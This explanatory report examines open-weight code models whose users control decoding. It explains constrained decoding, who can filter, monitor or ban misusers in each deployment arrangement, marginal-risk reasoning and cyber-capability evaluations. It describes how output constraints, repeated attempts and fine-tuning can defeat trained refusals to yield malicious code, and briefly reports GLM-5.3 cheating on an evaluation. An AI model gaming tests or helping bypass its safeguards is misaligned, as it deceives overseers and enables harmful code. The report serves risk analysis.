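# Open-weight code models when downstream users control decoding: threat models, responsibility and release decisions

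## What is decoding, and who controls it when a code model's weights are public?

An open-weight code model is a language model that writes and edits software and whose trained parameters anyone can download. Programmers use these models to complete lines, fix bugs and drive coding agents, which are programs that carry out longer tasks by reading files, running commands and checking the results. Some programmers use the model over the internet on someone else's server, while others run their own copy. Running a copy gives them decoding control, which is the power to choose the settings and rules that determine how the model's output becomes text.

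A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing the model's knowledge. A company with a closed model does not publish its weights. An "open-weight" release is less complete than an "open source" one. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 but not its complete training data or every part of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

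### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters: a word, part of a word, a bracket, a run of spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on the theory of constrained decoding, writes it this way:

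$$p(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t(v))}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp(\ell_t(w))}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, $\ell_t(v)$ is the score of token $v$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one.

The weights supply only these probabilities, and decoding is the process that turns them into output. Separate software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The person running the software can adjust how it picks tokens. The temperature setting divides the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities. A low temperature makes the most likely token dominate, while a high one makes the probabilities more even. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as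 it takes for their probabilities to reach a chosen total.

### Output constraints

An output constraint goes further than either setting. It is a rule, applied during decoding, that limits the output to a given form, such as valid Python or valid JSON (a text format in which programs exchange data). At each step a parser follows the text so far and works out which tokens could come next without putting the required form out of reach. The decoding software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales what remains. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probabilities are

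$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \qquad q(v) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose a model has generated the Python code `total = sum(prices`, and the next token could be a closing square bracket with probability 0.5, a closing round bracket with probability 0.3 or a comma with probability 0.2. No square bracket is open, so closing one would cause a syntax error. The constraint therefore excludes the square bracket, even though it is the most likely token, and would still exclude it if its probability were 0.99. The other two probabilities sum to 0.5. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for the round bracket and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the comma, which keeps the ratio between them at three to two.

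Prompting and further training only shift probabilities, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, whereas a mask removes continuations altogether. If the constraint software is exact, any output that the model completes will fit the grammar. A completed program may still compute the wrong thing, and the model may never complete one.

Masking can also distort the relative probabilities of valid outputs. The mask checks only whether a token can still lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose two opening tokens are both permitted, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the model would go on to a valid output 10% of the time after the first and 90% of the time after the second. Without the mask, the second token would begin 0.36 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 86%, of the valid outputs. The masked decoder still picks it only 40% of the time, because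 both tokens are permitted. In the other 60% of runs, the mask will probably have to force the model later into text to which the model assigned low probability. *Attention Meets Reachability* states the general result that masked decoding is not the same as sampling from the model's own valid outputs. Sampling from those outputs exactly is generally impractical, according to *GrammarRL* (2026), which instead trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards it for whole outputs.

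Developers accept these drawbacks because small formatting errors can break software. A missing bracket stops a program from running, and a friendly sentence before a JSON record can break the program that reads it. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models on a server. In an example from its documentation, *Structured Outputs*, the language model must give a car's brand, model and type, choosing the type from a list of four. A tracker in vLLM updates the set of valid tokens as the language model fills in each field, according to the software company Red Hat (2025). *GRID* (2026) applies constraints to the database queries that businesses run on their data.

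Constraints are useful only if they don't make models too slow. The naive method, as *GRID* describes it, parses the entire text again for every candidate token at every step. Current constraint software such as XGrammar and llguidance avoids most of that work by preparing the grammar in advance or by updating the parser as each token arrives. According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), such methods substantially reduce the overhead. Many users probably rely on constraints without writing any themselves. When a coding agent calls a tool, for example to open a file, the call must follow an exact format, and AWS's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling* explains that vLLM internally turns the tool's description into an output constraint.

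### The open-weight models people use for code

Most of the leading models are general models that their developers trained heavily on programming. For example, Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists long-horizon coding first among the model's intended uses. The table lists the main open-weight models with a recorded release date.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
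| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | early November 2026 | unconfirmed |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 License |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 30 July 2026 | MIT |
| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | July 2026 | unconfirmed |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Alibaba | February 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Beam | Reflection AI | planned for October 2026 | Apache 2.0 (planned) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the newest model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that its weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, on 5 November, but didn't name a licence. Beam is the least certain entry because Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) described a planned release, with safety testing still under way. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Laguna S 2.1, the two models built most narrowly for programming, are also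 the smallest, at 80 billion parameters (The Decoder, *Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next delivers solid coding performance in a compact package*) and 118 billion (The Decoder, *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*, 2026).

Which of these models is best depends on the test. FrontierCode 2.0 takes 132 tasks from real open-source projects and scores each answer by whether the project's maintainers would accept it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the successor to the DeepSeek model in the table, scored 28% in late October, the highest of any model whose weights were then public, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, but it beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 46 points to 32 on the broader index that includes this test. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also had 32 points on that index, and the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led with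 58. In mid-October, users voting blind on the Arena site ranked Kimi K3 tenth for code and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro eleventh. The two were one point apart in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), well within the margin of error.

MIT and Apache 2.0 are open-source licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, in The Indian Express, explains that the Kimi K3 licence starts from the same permissions and adds conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence also requires users to obey the law, but it sets no conditions on how they decode.

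### Refusals and safeguards

Developers train most models, open or closed, to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal. Refusal is a built-in safeguard, a term for either safety behaviour or a lack of dangerous knowledge that comes with the weights. Moonshot says it built the second kind into Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

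External safeguards, such as input and output filters, usage monitoring and account bans, are separate from the weights and work only where somebody operates them. Anthropic, whose models are closed, banned and reported accounts that had misused them, according to CBS News. A model's tendency to refuse comes with every copy of the weights, but a refusal is made of tokens like any other output, so it depends on decoding.

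### Who controls decoding in each arrangement

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model as its own service. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro this way from 23 October, about two weeks before the weights came out, through its apps and its API (the interface other programs use to send requests). The developer operates the decoding software and decides which settings customers can change. It can offer constraints, limit them to certain forms or withdraw them later. Customers can choose among the options it offers, but every request still passes through the developer's servers.

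Once the weights are public, other companies can become hosts, which run the model on their own servers and sell access or give it away. NVIDIA began hosting DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 17 August, eighteen days after the weights were released, and DeepSeek plays no part in the decoding there. NVIDIA (2026) tells customers that it neither owns nor developed the model, and places the trial service under its own terms.

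How much control a host's customers have over decoding depends on the software the host runs and which features it leaves on. vLLM supports constraints by default and reads them from each request. The sender can require the output to be one of a fixed list of answers, text that matches a pattern, JSON with specified fields, or text that follows a complete grammar. A host that offers vLLM to customers without removing these constraint settings from their requests therefore lets them control decoding in this way. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence uses a similar idea of customer control, defining "Model as a Service" by whether the customer has "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The licence does not define "parameters", though decoding settings would be a natural reading.

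The same clause leaves out finished products in which the model only powers particular features. In these, a product builder, such as the maker of a code editor with a built-in assistant, writes the instructions, fixes the output format and chooses the tools, and the person typing usually sees none of this. A builder that runs the weights itself has full control over decoding, but one that buys from a host has only the control the host allows. Some requests also pass through a relay, a company that forwards them to models hosted elsewhere, and then there may be no single party that knows every setting that shaped an answer.

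A downstream user (anyone who runs, adapts, hosts or builds on a model after its release) can also skip all the intermediaries and run a private copy. That user chooses the decoding software, settings and constraints, and can edit the software. The developer can only recommend settings. For local copies of V4 Flash, DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 for agent work and 1.0 otherwise, but users can choose other values. Requests to a private copy don't go to the developer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes locally hosted models as harder to monitor than hosted ones, or impossible to monitor.

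Whoever runs the software controls decoding, even on rented hardware. Solaiman and colleagues count rented cloud servers as self-hosting, and AWS, which rents out such servers, documents the same vLLM constraints for its own AI chips.

Cost still keeps many people from running the largest models. Digital Trends estimates that the weights of Kimi K3 take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Holding them takes ten NVIDIA H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. Solaiman and colleagues give an early-2025 price of about $32,000 per chip, which comes to some $320,000 for ten, before servers, electricity and working memory. Cloud providers and large companies were therefore likely to be the first to offer the model at scale. Small coding models need much less hardware. Qwen3-Coder-Next uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and The Decoder reports that it works with Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp,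 which run models on personal computers. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a common practice, its weights would need about 40 gigabytes, which a well-equipped workstation can hold.

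## Why does control of decoding change the threat model?

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what access and skill they have, and what the defender can do about it. A developer that runs its own model can read requests, block some of them, close accounts and change the software quickly. These powers belong to whoever operates the server, so the developer loses them when someone else runs the model. The table shows who holds them in each of the four arrangements.

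| Control | Developer's own service | Outside host | Product built on the model | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | Developer | Host | Builder, and its host if it has one | Only the user |
| Monitor use | Developer | Host | Builder; its host sees the requests but may not know who typed them | Only the user |
| Ban a misuser | Developer | Host | Builder can ban a customer; its host can cut off the builder | Nobody |
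| Patch the model | Developer | Host, if it installs the new weights | Whoever runs the weights | The user, if they want to |
| Withdraw a decoding feature | Developer | Host | Builder or its host | Nobody |

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw a faulty version from everyone using it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish corrected weights,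 but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3.

The same model can be in all four columns at once. If Moonshot bans someone from its own Kimi K3.1 Pro service, they can go to another company that hosts the model. If that host bans them too, they can run a private copy, provided they can pay for the hardware. The developer therefore has to plan for the least protected arrangement that someone intent on misuse can afford.

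### Safeguards as default settings

When a developer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the result applies to the weights as run with particular software and settings. The developer's own service keeps that combination fixed, so the result holds for every customer. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the software and settings, so the tested refusal behaviour becomes a default, much like the temperature that DeepSeek recommends for V4 Flash. Users can also turn off any filter that the developer ships with the weights, although Casper and colleagues think such filters can be very valuable.

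Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release, and they worry mostly about further training that undoes it. Their list of changes that a worst-case analysis should cover includes fine-tuning, pruning, merging and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), but not output constraints. Output constraints probably belong there, because decoding can change what a model does without changing its weights. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, reported that ordinary code-format constraints can make trained refusals ineffective, and proposed a training remedy.

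A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to do what it was trained to decline. Most jailbreaks look odd to anyone who reads them, but an ordinary code-format constraint doesn't, because programmers routinely set one to keep their software from breaking.

### Why a harmless constraint is hard to police

A rule that requires valid Python is the same rule whether the person who sets it is building a code editor or writing malware. A signal helps to find misusers only if they send it more often than other people do. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $M$ stands for a malicious request, $H$ for an honest one and $C$ for the presence of a constraint, then

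$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(H \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid H)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(H)}$$

When malicious and honest requests carry constraints equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1, and seeing a constraint doesn't change the odds that a request is malicious. Even a moderate difference helps little. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and every malicious request carries a constraint, but so do half of the honest ones. A rule that flags constraints would then flag about 5,000 honest requests for every malicious one.

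Honest use of decoding constraints is common. *The Format Tax* (2026) calls structured output, such as JSON, the default interface between language models and other software. Major providers offer it as a standard feature, according to *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on chatbots that help programmers analyse code. A host that withdrew constraints would break its customers' tool calls and database queries. The request, the generated code and the account's other activity give the host better evidence of misuse, but only the user can see these when running a private copy of the model.

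### How hosted services handle refusals in a fixed format

If a customer requires output in a fixed format, such as one with fields for a name and a price, a refusal written as a sentence doesn't fit. Companies that sell access to closed models have had to decide what happens when the model declines such a request.

OpenAI promised in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that with Structured Outputs, the model could still refuse unsafe requests and customers' programs could detect the refusals. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the response carries a refusal in a separate field because a refusal does not necessarily follow the customer's schema (the description of which fields the output must have). The response also carries a label if a content filter stops the output partway.

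Anthropic gives refusals priority over the customer's required output format. Its documentation warns that the output of a refused request may not match the customer's schema, and that the response will give "refusal" as the reason it stopped. According to the documentation, a refusal also arrives as a successful response with the policy category attached, so a developer who monitors only the error rate will miss it.

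Both designs let the model leave the required format, and both depend on software that the provider runs around the model. The documentation describes the intended behaviour but gives no figures for how often it works. One builder complained on OpenAI's forum, in *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, that refusals were appearing inside the required format while the refusal field stayed empty, though this is a single anecdote. OpenAI cautions that the model will always try to fit the schema, even when the input is unrelated to it, and may therefore invent content. It advises builders to tell the model what to return in such cases.

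Downloaded weights come with none of this. Someone who runs a private copy has a separate channel for refusals only if their serving software provides one and they leave it on.

Providers have also restricted some decoding options:

- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told customers in 2025 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both, along with top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens), according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.
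- OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature only when the customer has switched reasoning off, according to Braintrust, which makes tools for AI developers.
- In August 2025 Microsoft listed temperature, top-p and the settings that reveal or adjust the probabilities of single tokens as unsupported on the reasoning models it hosts.
- Anthropic caps the complexity of schemas, for example at 20 strictly formatted tools per request, and OpenAI supports only part of the standard schema language.

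Anthropic says its caps exist because complex schemas take time to compile, and OpenAI cites performance and technical reasons, so these limits should not be read as safety measures. They matter here because each provider could impose them on all its customers at once. Moonshot or DeepSeek could do the same on its own service, but could not limit copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

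### Malicious operators and honest builders

Control of decoding creates two separate problems. The first is a malicious operator who runs the model and chooses settings to produce harmful code. The second is an honest product builder who wants a coding assistant that returns only code, so adds a constraint, checks that the code runs and ships the product. If the constraint has also weakened the model's refusals, checking that the code runs will not detect this. A customer can then ask the assistant for something harmful without needing hardware or knowledge of decoding, and may not know that the model would normally have declined.

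The two cases leave the defender in different positions. Once a malicious operator has a private copy, the developer can do nothing more about that copy. An honest builder can still filter, monitor and ban, and will usually want to once somebody explains the problem. A warning in the model's documentation is therefore useful to builders, while a malicious operator will ignore it. (Who answers for the harm when a builder's customer misuses the product is a separate question.)

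No published study seems to have measured whether ordinary products with output constraints refuse fewer harmful requests, so it is unclear how often the honest builder's problem occurs. The nearest non-adversarial evidence concerns restaurant orders. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn a customer's words into an order, with and without an enforced JSON schema. It counted cases of "unsafe acceptance", which include orders that a model should have rejected because of an allergy. In one case, a customer asked for no dairy and then for cheese sauce on the fries, and Qwen3 accepted the order with the schema enforced.

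Enforcing the schema had mixed effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered unsafe acceptance from 13.3% to 8.3%. Gemma-2-2B always produced valid JSON under the schema, but its unsafe acceptance rate was 41.7% and it handled only 2% of orders correctly. Checking only the format would have missed these failures. Errors in food orders differ from failures to refuse malware requests, however, and the study doesn't settle how enforcing a schema affects refusals.

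Fine-tuning is a closer parallel. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safety behaviour. This makes it plausible that users could also weaken it by accident through decoding, but does not measure how common such accidents are.

### Which actors can do what

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on existing software and ready-made bypass tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model with public tools on a single server. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. The operator of a closed service can exclude some of these people, but people in all four tiers can download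 public weights.

Even users in the lowest tier can control decoding, because the existing software they use to run a model lets them choose its settings. Changing the weights requires at least the abilities of a skilled developer.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026), James Zhang, who is not the Zhang of the June paper, describes actors in finer detail, using six attributes with four or five tiers each. He argues that the attributes indicate much about risk only in combination. The table below gives the range of each attribute, and its last two columns give a rough estimate of the minimum each misuser in the cases above would need.

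| Attribute | Range | Customer misusing a builder's product | Operator of a small private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts an existing interface, up to redefining what is possible | Prompts an existing interface | Runs their own model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None, up to intuitive mastery | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster, up to an institution | One person | One person |
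| Infrastructure | Public resources, up to large facilities | Public resources | Public resources |
| Money | Under $1,000, up to more than $10 million | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time | Under 24 hours, up to more than six months | Under 24 hours | A day to a week |

Neither misuser needs AI expertise. Domain knowledge matters more, because a person who can't tell working malware from broken code gets less out of a model that no longer refuses.

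Zhang also surveyed the safety policies that twelve developers had published as of April 2026. Several described no threat actor at all or used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek had largely not published this kind of information. Z.AI's part in the November framework is a start, but open-weight developers, who lose the most control over their models on release, have so far said the least publicly about whom they are guarding against.

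### Many attempts with nobody watching

A developer might reply that its model still refuses almost every time. For a hosted service that can be reassuring. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer on any one attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability that it refuses $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

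With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. (These numbers are illustrative.) A safer model with $p = 0.1\%$ reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts, which a user running a small model privately might complete overnight. If a host closes the account after five attempts, the probability for the 1% model is only about 5%. The weights and refusal rate are the same as in the 100-attempt case, so the difference comes entirely from the host's limit on attempts.

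User control of decoding also complicates testing before release. Testers often report the share of tasks a model completes at least once in five tries, or in a hundred. Zhang asks which better reflects the time and money a given actor has. For a private copy, a hundred tries is more realistic.

Repeated attempts may not be independent, so the true chance could be lower or higher than 63%. Suppose the 1% is an average over many different requests, and the model always answers one harmful request in a hundred and never answers the other ninety-nine. The average chance then stays at 1% even if each request is repeated a hundred times. Because the formula is concave in $p$, any variation between requests around an average of 1% gives an average chance somewhere between 1% and 63% after a hundred repeats. A low temperature also makes repeats less useful, since the model tends to give the same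 answer again. But people learn from refusals and change what they ask, and if that raises $p$ as they go, 63% is too low.

A harmful answer may also be useless, because the code might not run or the user might not recognise the one answer in a hundred that does. Repeated attempts make a small failure rate less reassuring, but the formula doesn't directly predict harm.

### Could the user simply retrain the model?

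Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model, which suggests that decoding control adds little to the threat. Good evidence supports this objection. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Tse and colleagues explain that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users only have to download it.

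Retraining a model takes more skill than running one. Zhang's five-tier scale of technical sophistication puts running one's own model in the second tier and altering its weights in the fourth. A ready-made altered copy removes that difference, but someone has to produce one for that model first, and the person who downloads it has to trust a stranger's file. Casper and colleagues note that long chains of modification and redistribution make it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. The need for skill therefore gives some protection just after a release, and less later.

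Fine-tuning generally needs more memory than running the model, and for that reason Tse and colleagues expect the largest open-weight models to stay mostly with well-resourced actors. Changing an output constraint needs no computing resources beyond those used to run the model. How much this saves compared with fine-tuning depends on the model's size. For a smaller model such as Qwen3-Coder-Next, one rented server may be enough for fine-tuning, so changing the constraint instead saves little.

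The objection is much weaker for hosted services. If a host passes constraint settings through to the model, a customer can choose the constraint without access to the weights. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues point out can override safeguards too. Where a host doesn't, the customer can't retrain the model but may be able to control decoding. The host can still filter, monitor and ban.

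The objection also does not cover accidents. An honest builder with no reason to remove a model's refusals still has a very good reason to constrain its decoding.

The objection therefore mostly holds for a capable malicious operator running a small model on a private machine, for whom control of decoding is a convenience. It fails for hosted access and for products whose builders don't know what their decoding settings do. In both cases someone other than the misuser can still intervene, so a threat model that covers only retraining omits the part of the problem that is easiest to fix.

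### What a constraint cannot add

A decoding constraint only rules out options, so it can't give a model an ability it lacked. If a model can't write a certain kind of attack code, forcing it to write valid Python will produce valid Python that doesn't carry out the attack.

Decoding constraints often make open-weight models somewhat worse at their tasks. *The Format Tax* found lower accuracy with structured output in most of the combinations of open-weight model, task and format that it tested, although letting the model reason freely first recovered most of the loss. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. But a constraint that suits the target code can help, according to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), and it helps a small model such as Gemma-2-2B more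 than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. The gain probably comes from preventing slips in code that the small model could almost write already.

What the model can do limits the harm that follows from a weakened refusal. If Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data worked as intended, no output constraint will supply the missing knowledge of cyberattacks.

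## How much harm can these models do, and compared with what?

How much harm an open-weight model adds also depends on what a misuser could do without it. Someone who can already get the same help from a free hacking tool or a closed model gains little from another set of public weights. Researchers call the difference marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. For any one threat, the definition amounts to

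$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

where $R$ is the expected harm from that threat. Nobody can observe both terms, because a developer either releases a model or doesn't, so every estimate depends on a comparison with something else. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for making that comparison:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
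2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They wrote that none of these six could show on its own that open models had raised the risk, though being incomplete didn't make the studies wrong.

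Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. Defenders had the same tools, along with layered security and bounties for people who report bugs. As of February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low, though they judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The low rating covered only the search for flaws, and they noted that writing malware needs a separate analysis. The rating also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence, but events in 2026 cast doubt on both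 assumptions.

### Do small increases add up?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises an objection to judging releases one at a time: small increases in risk can add up across many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of twelve releases raises the expected harm from some threat by 5% over the level just before it. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after the twelfth release the expected harm is $1.05^{12} \approx 1.8$ times its starting level. The baseline also moves, since each released model becomes one of the "existing models" against which the next developer compares its own. Two companies about to release equally capable models could each justify their release by citing the other's.

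Supporters of the marginal-risk approach can reasonably reply that Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the day before release, including hypothetical ones. An analyst worried about accumulation can therefore measure against a fixed date, or against a world in which the developer sold access only through its own service. In the fifth step of their framework, the analyst also accounts for how defenders respond. Some of the twelve increases may disappear once people fix the flaws that the models help them find, in which case multiplying all twelve together overstates the total.

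The reply works better for a single developer than for a government. If an equally capable model is already public, one company that holds back its weights prevents little harm, however much harm all companies' releases do together. A government can influence many releases at once, so the total matters for its decisions. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework can't settle release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, consider the downsides of keeping a model closed, or cover risks that nobody has thought of yet.

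Tse and colleagues accept the marginal-risk approach but say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. They add that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because people later fine-tune the model and find new ways around its safeguards. They propose specifying in advance which changes should prompt a new evaluation.

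### How capable are the open-weight models?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a direct comparison called *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it picked as candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of their release. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suited someone technical with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert.

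AISI also ran them on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. For both tests, AISI looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and reported the time between the two release dates as the gap.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes similar comparisons. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The research group Epoch AI combines cyber test results into an index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index to place the newer GLM-5.3.

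| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
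| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | leading US models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarised its results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates how far V4-Pro lags. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model for cyber work even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks security skill or loses track during a long task.

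AISI warns that these findings cover only cyber ability, so they don't show how far behind open-weight models are in other areas, such as biology. They also don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

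UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appears to be CAISI's newest evaluation of an open-weight model. It came out four days before the weights did. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

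The evaluation also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The test gives the model each flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In the most serious outcome, the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. So a model only a few months behind the best closed models can still be much less capable, particularly when the closed models have just improved quickly. However, the evaluation was small and preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone.

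Private testers rank the models in much the same order. The security company Irregular found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified solution by Kimi K3 on the company's harder set of tasks. In a later Irregular test, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen attack scenarios at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

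In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code that the model had memorized in training played some part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can identify the change, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on new software. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so this may not affect the comparison between open and closed models much.

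The gap was narrower in a test by the company Vals, which ran models on two simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for Daybreak, a model that OpenAI reserves for trusted partners. The Geek's Russian news report, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, adds that the models were following multi-step instructions. Following instructions is easier than planning an attack unaided, which may explain why DeepSeek came so close.

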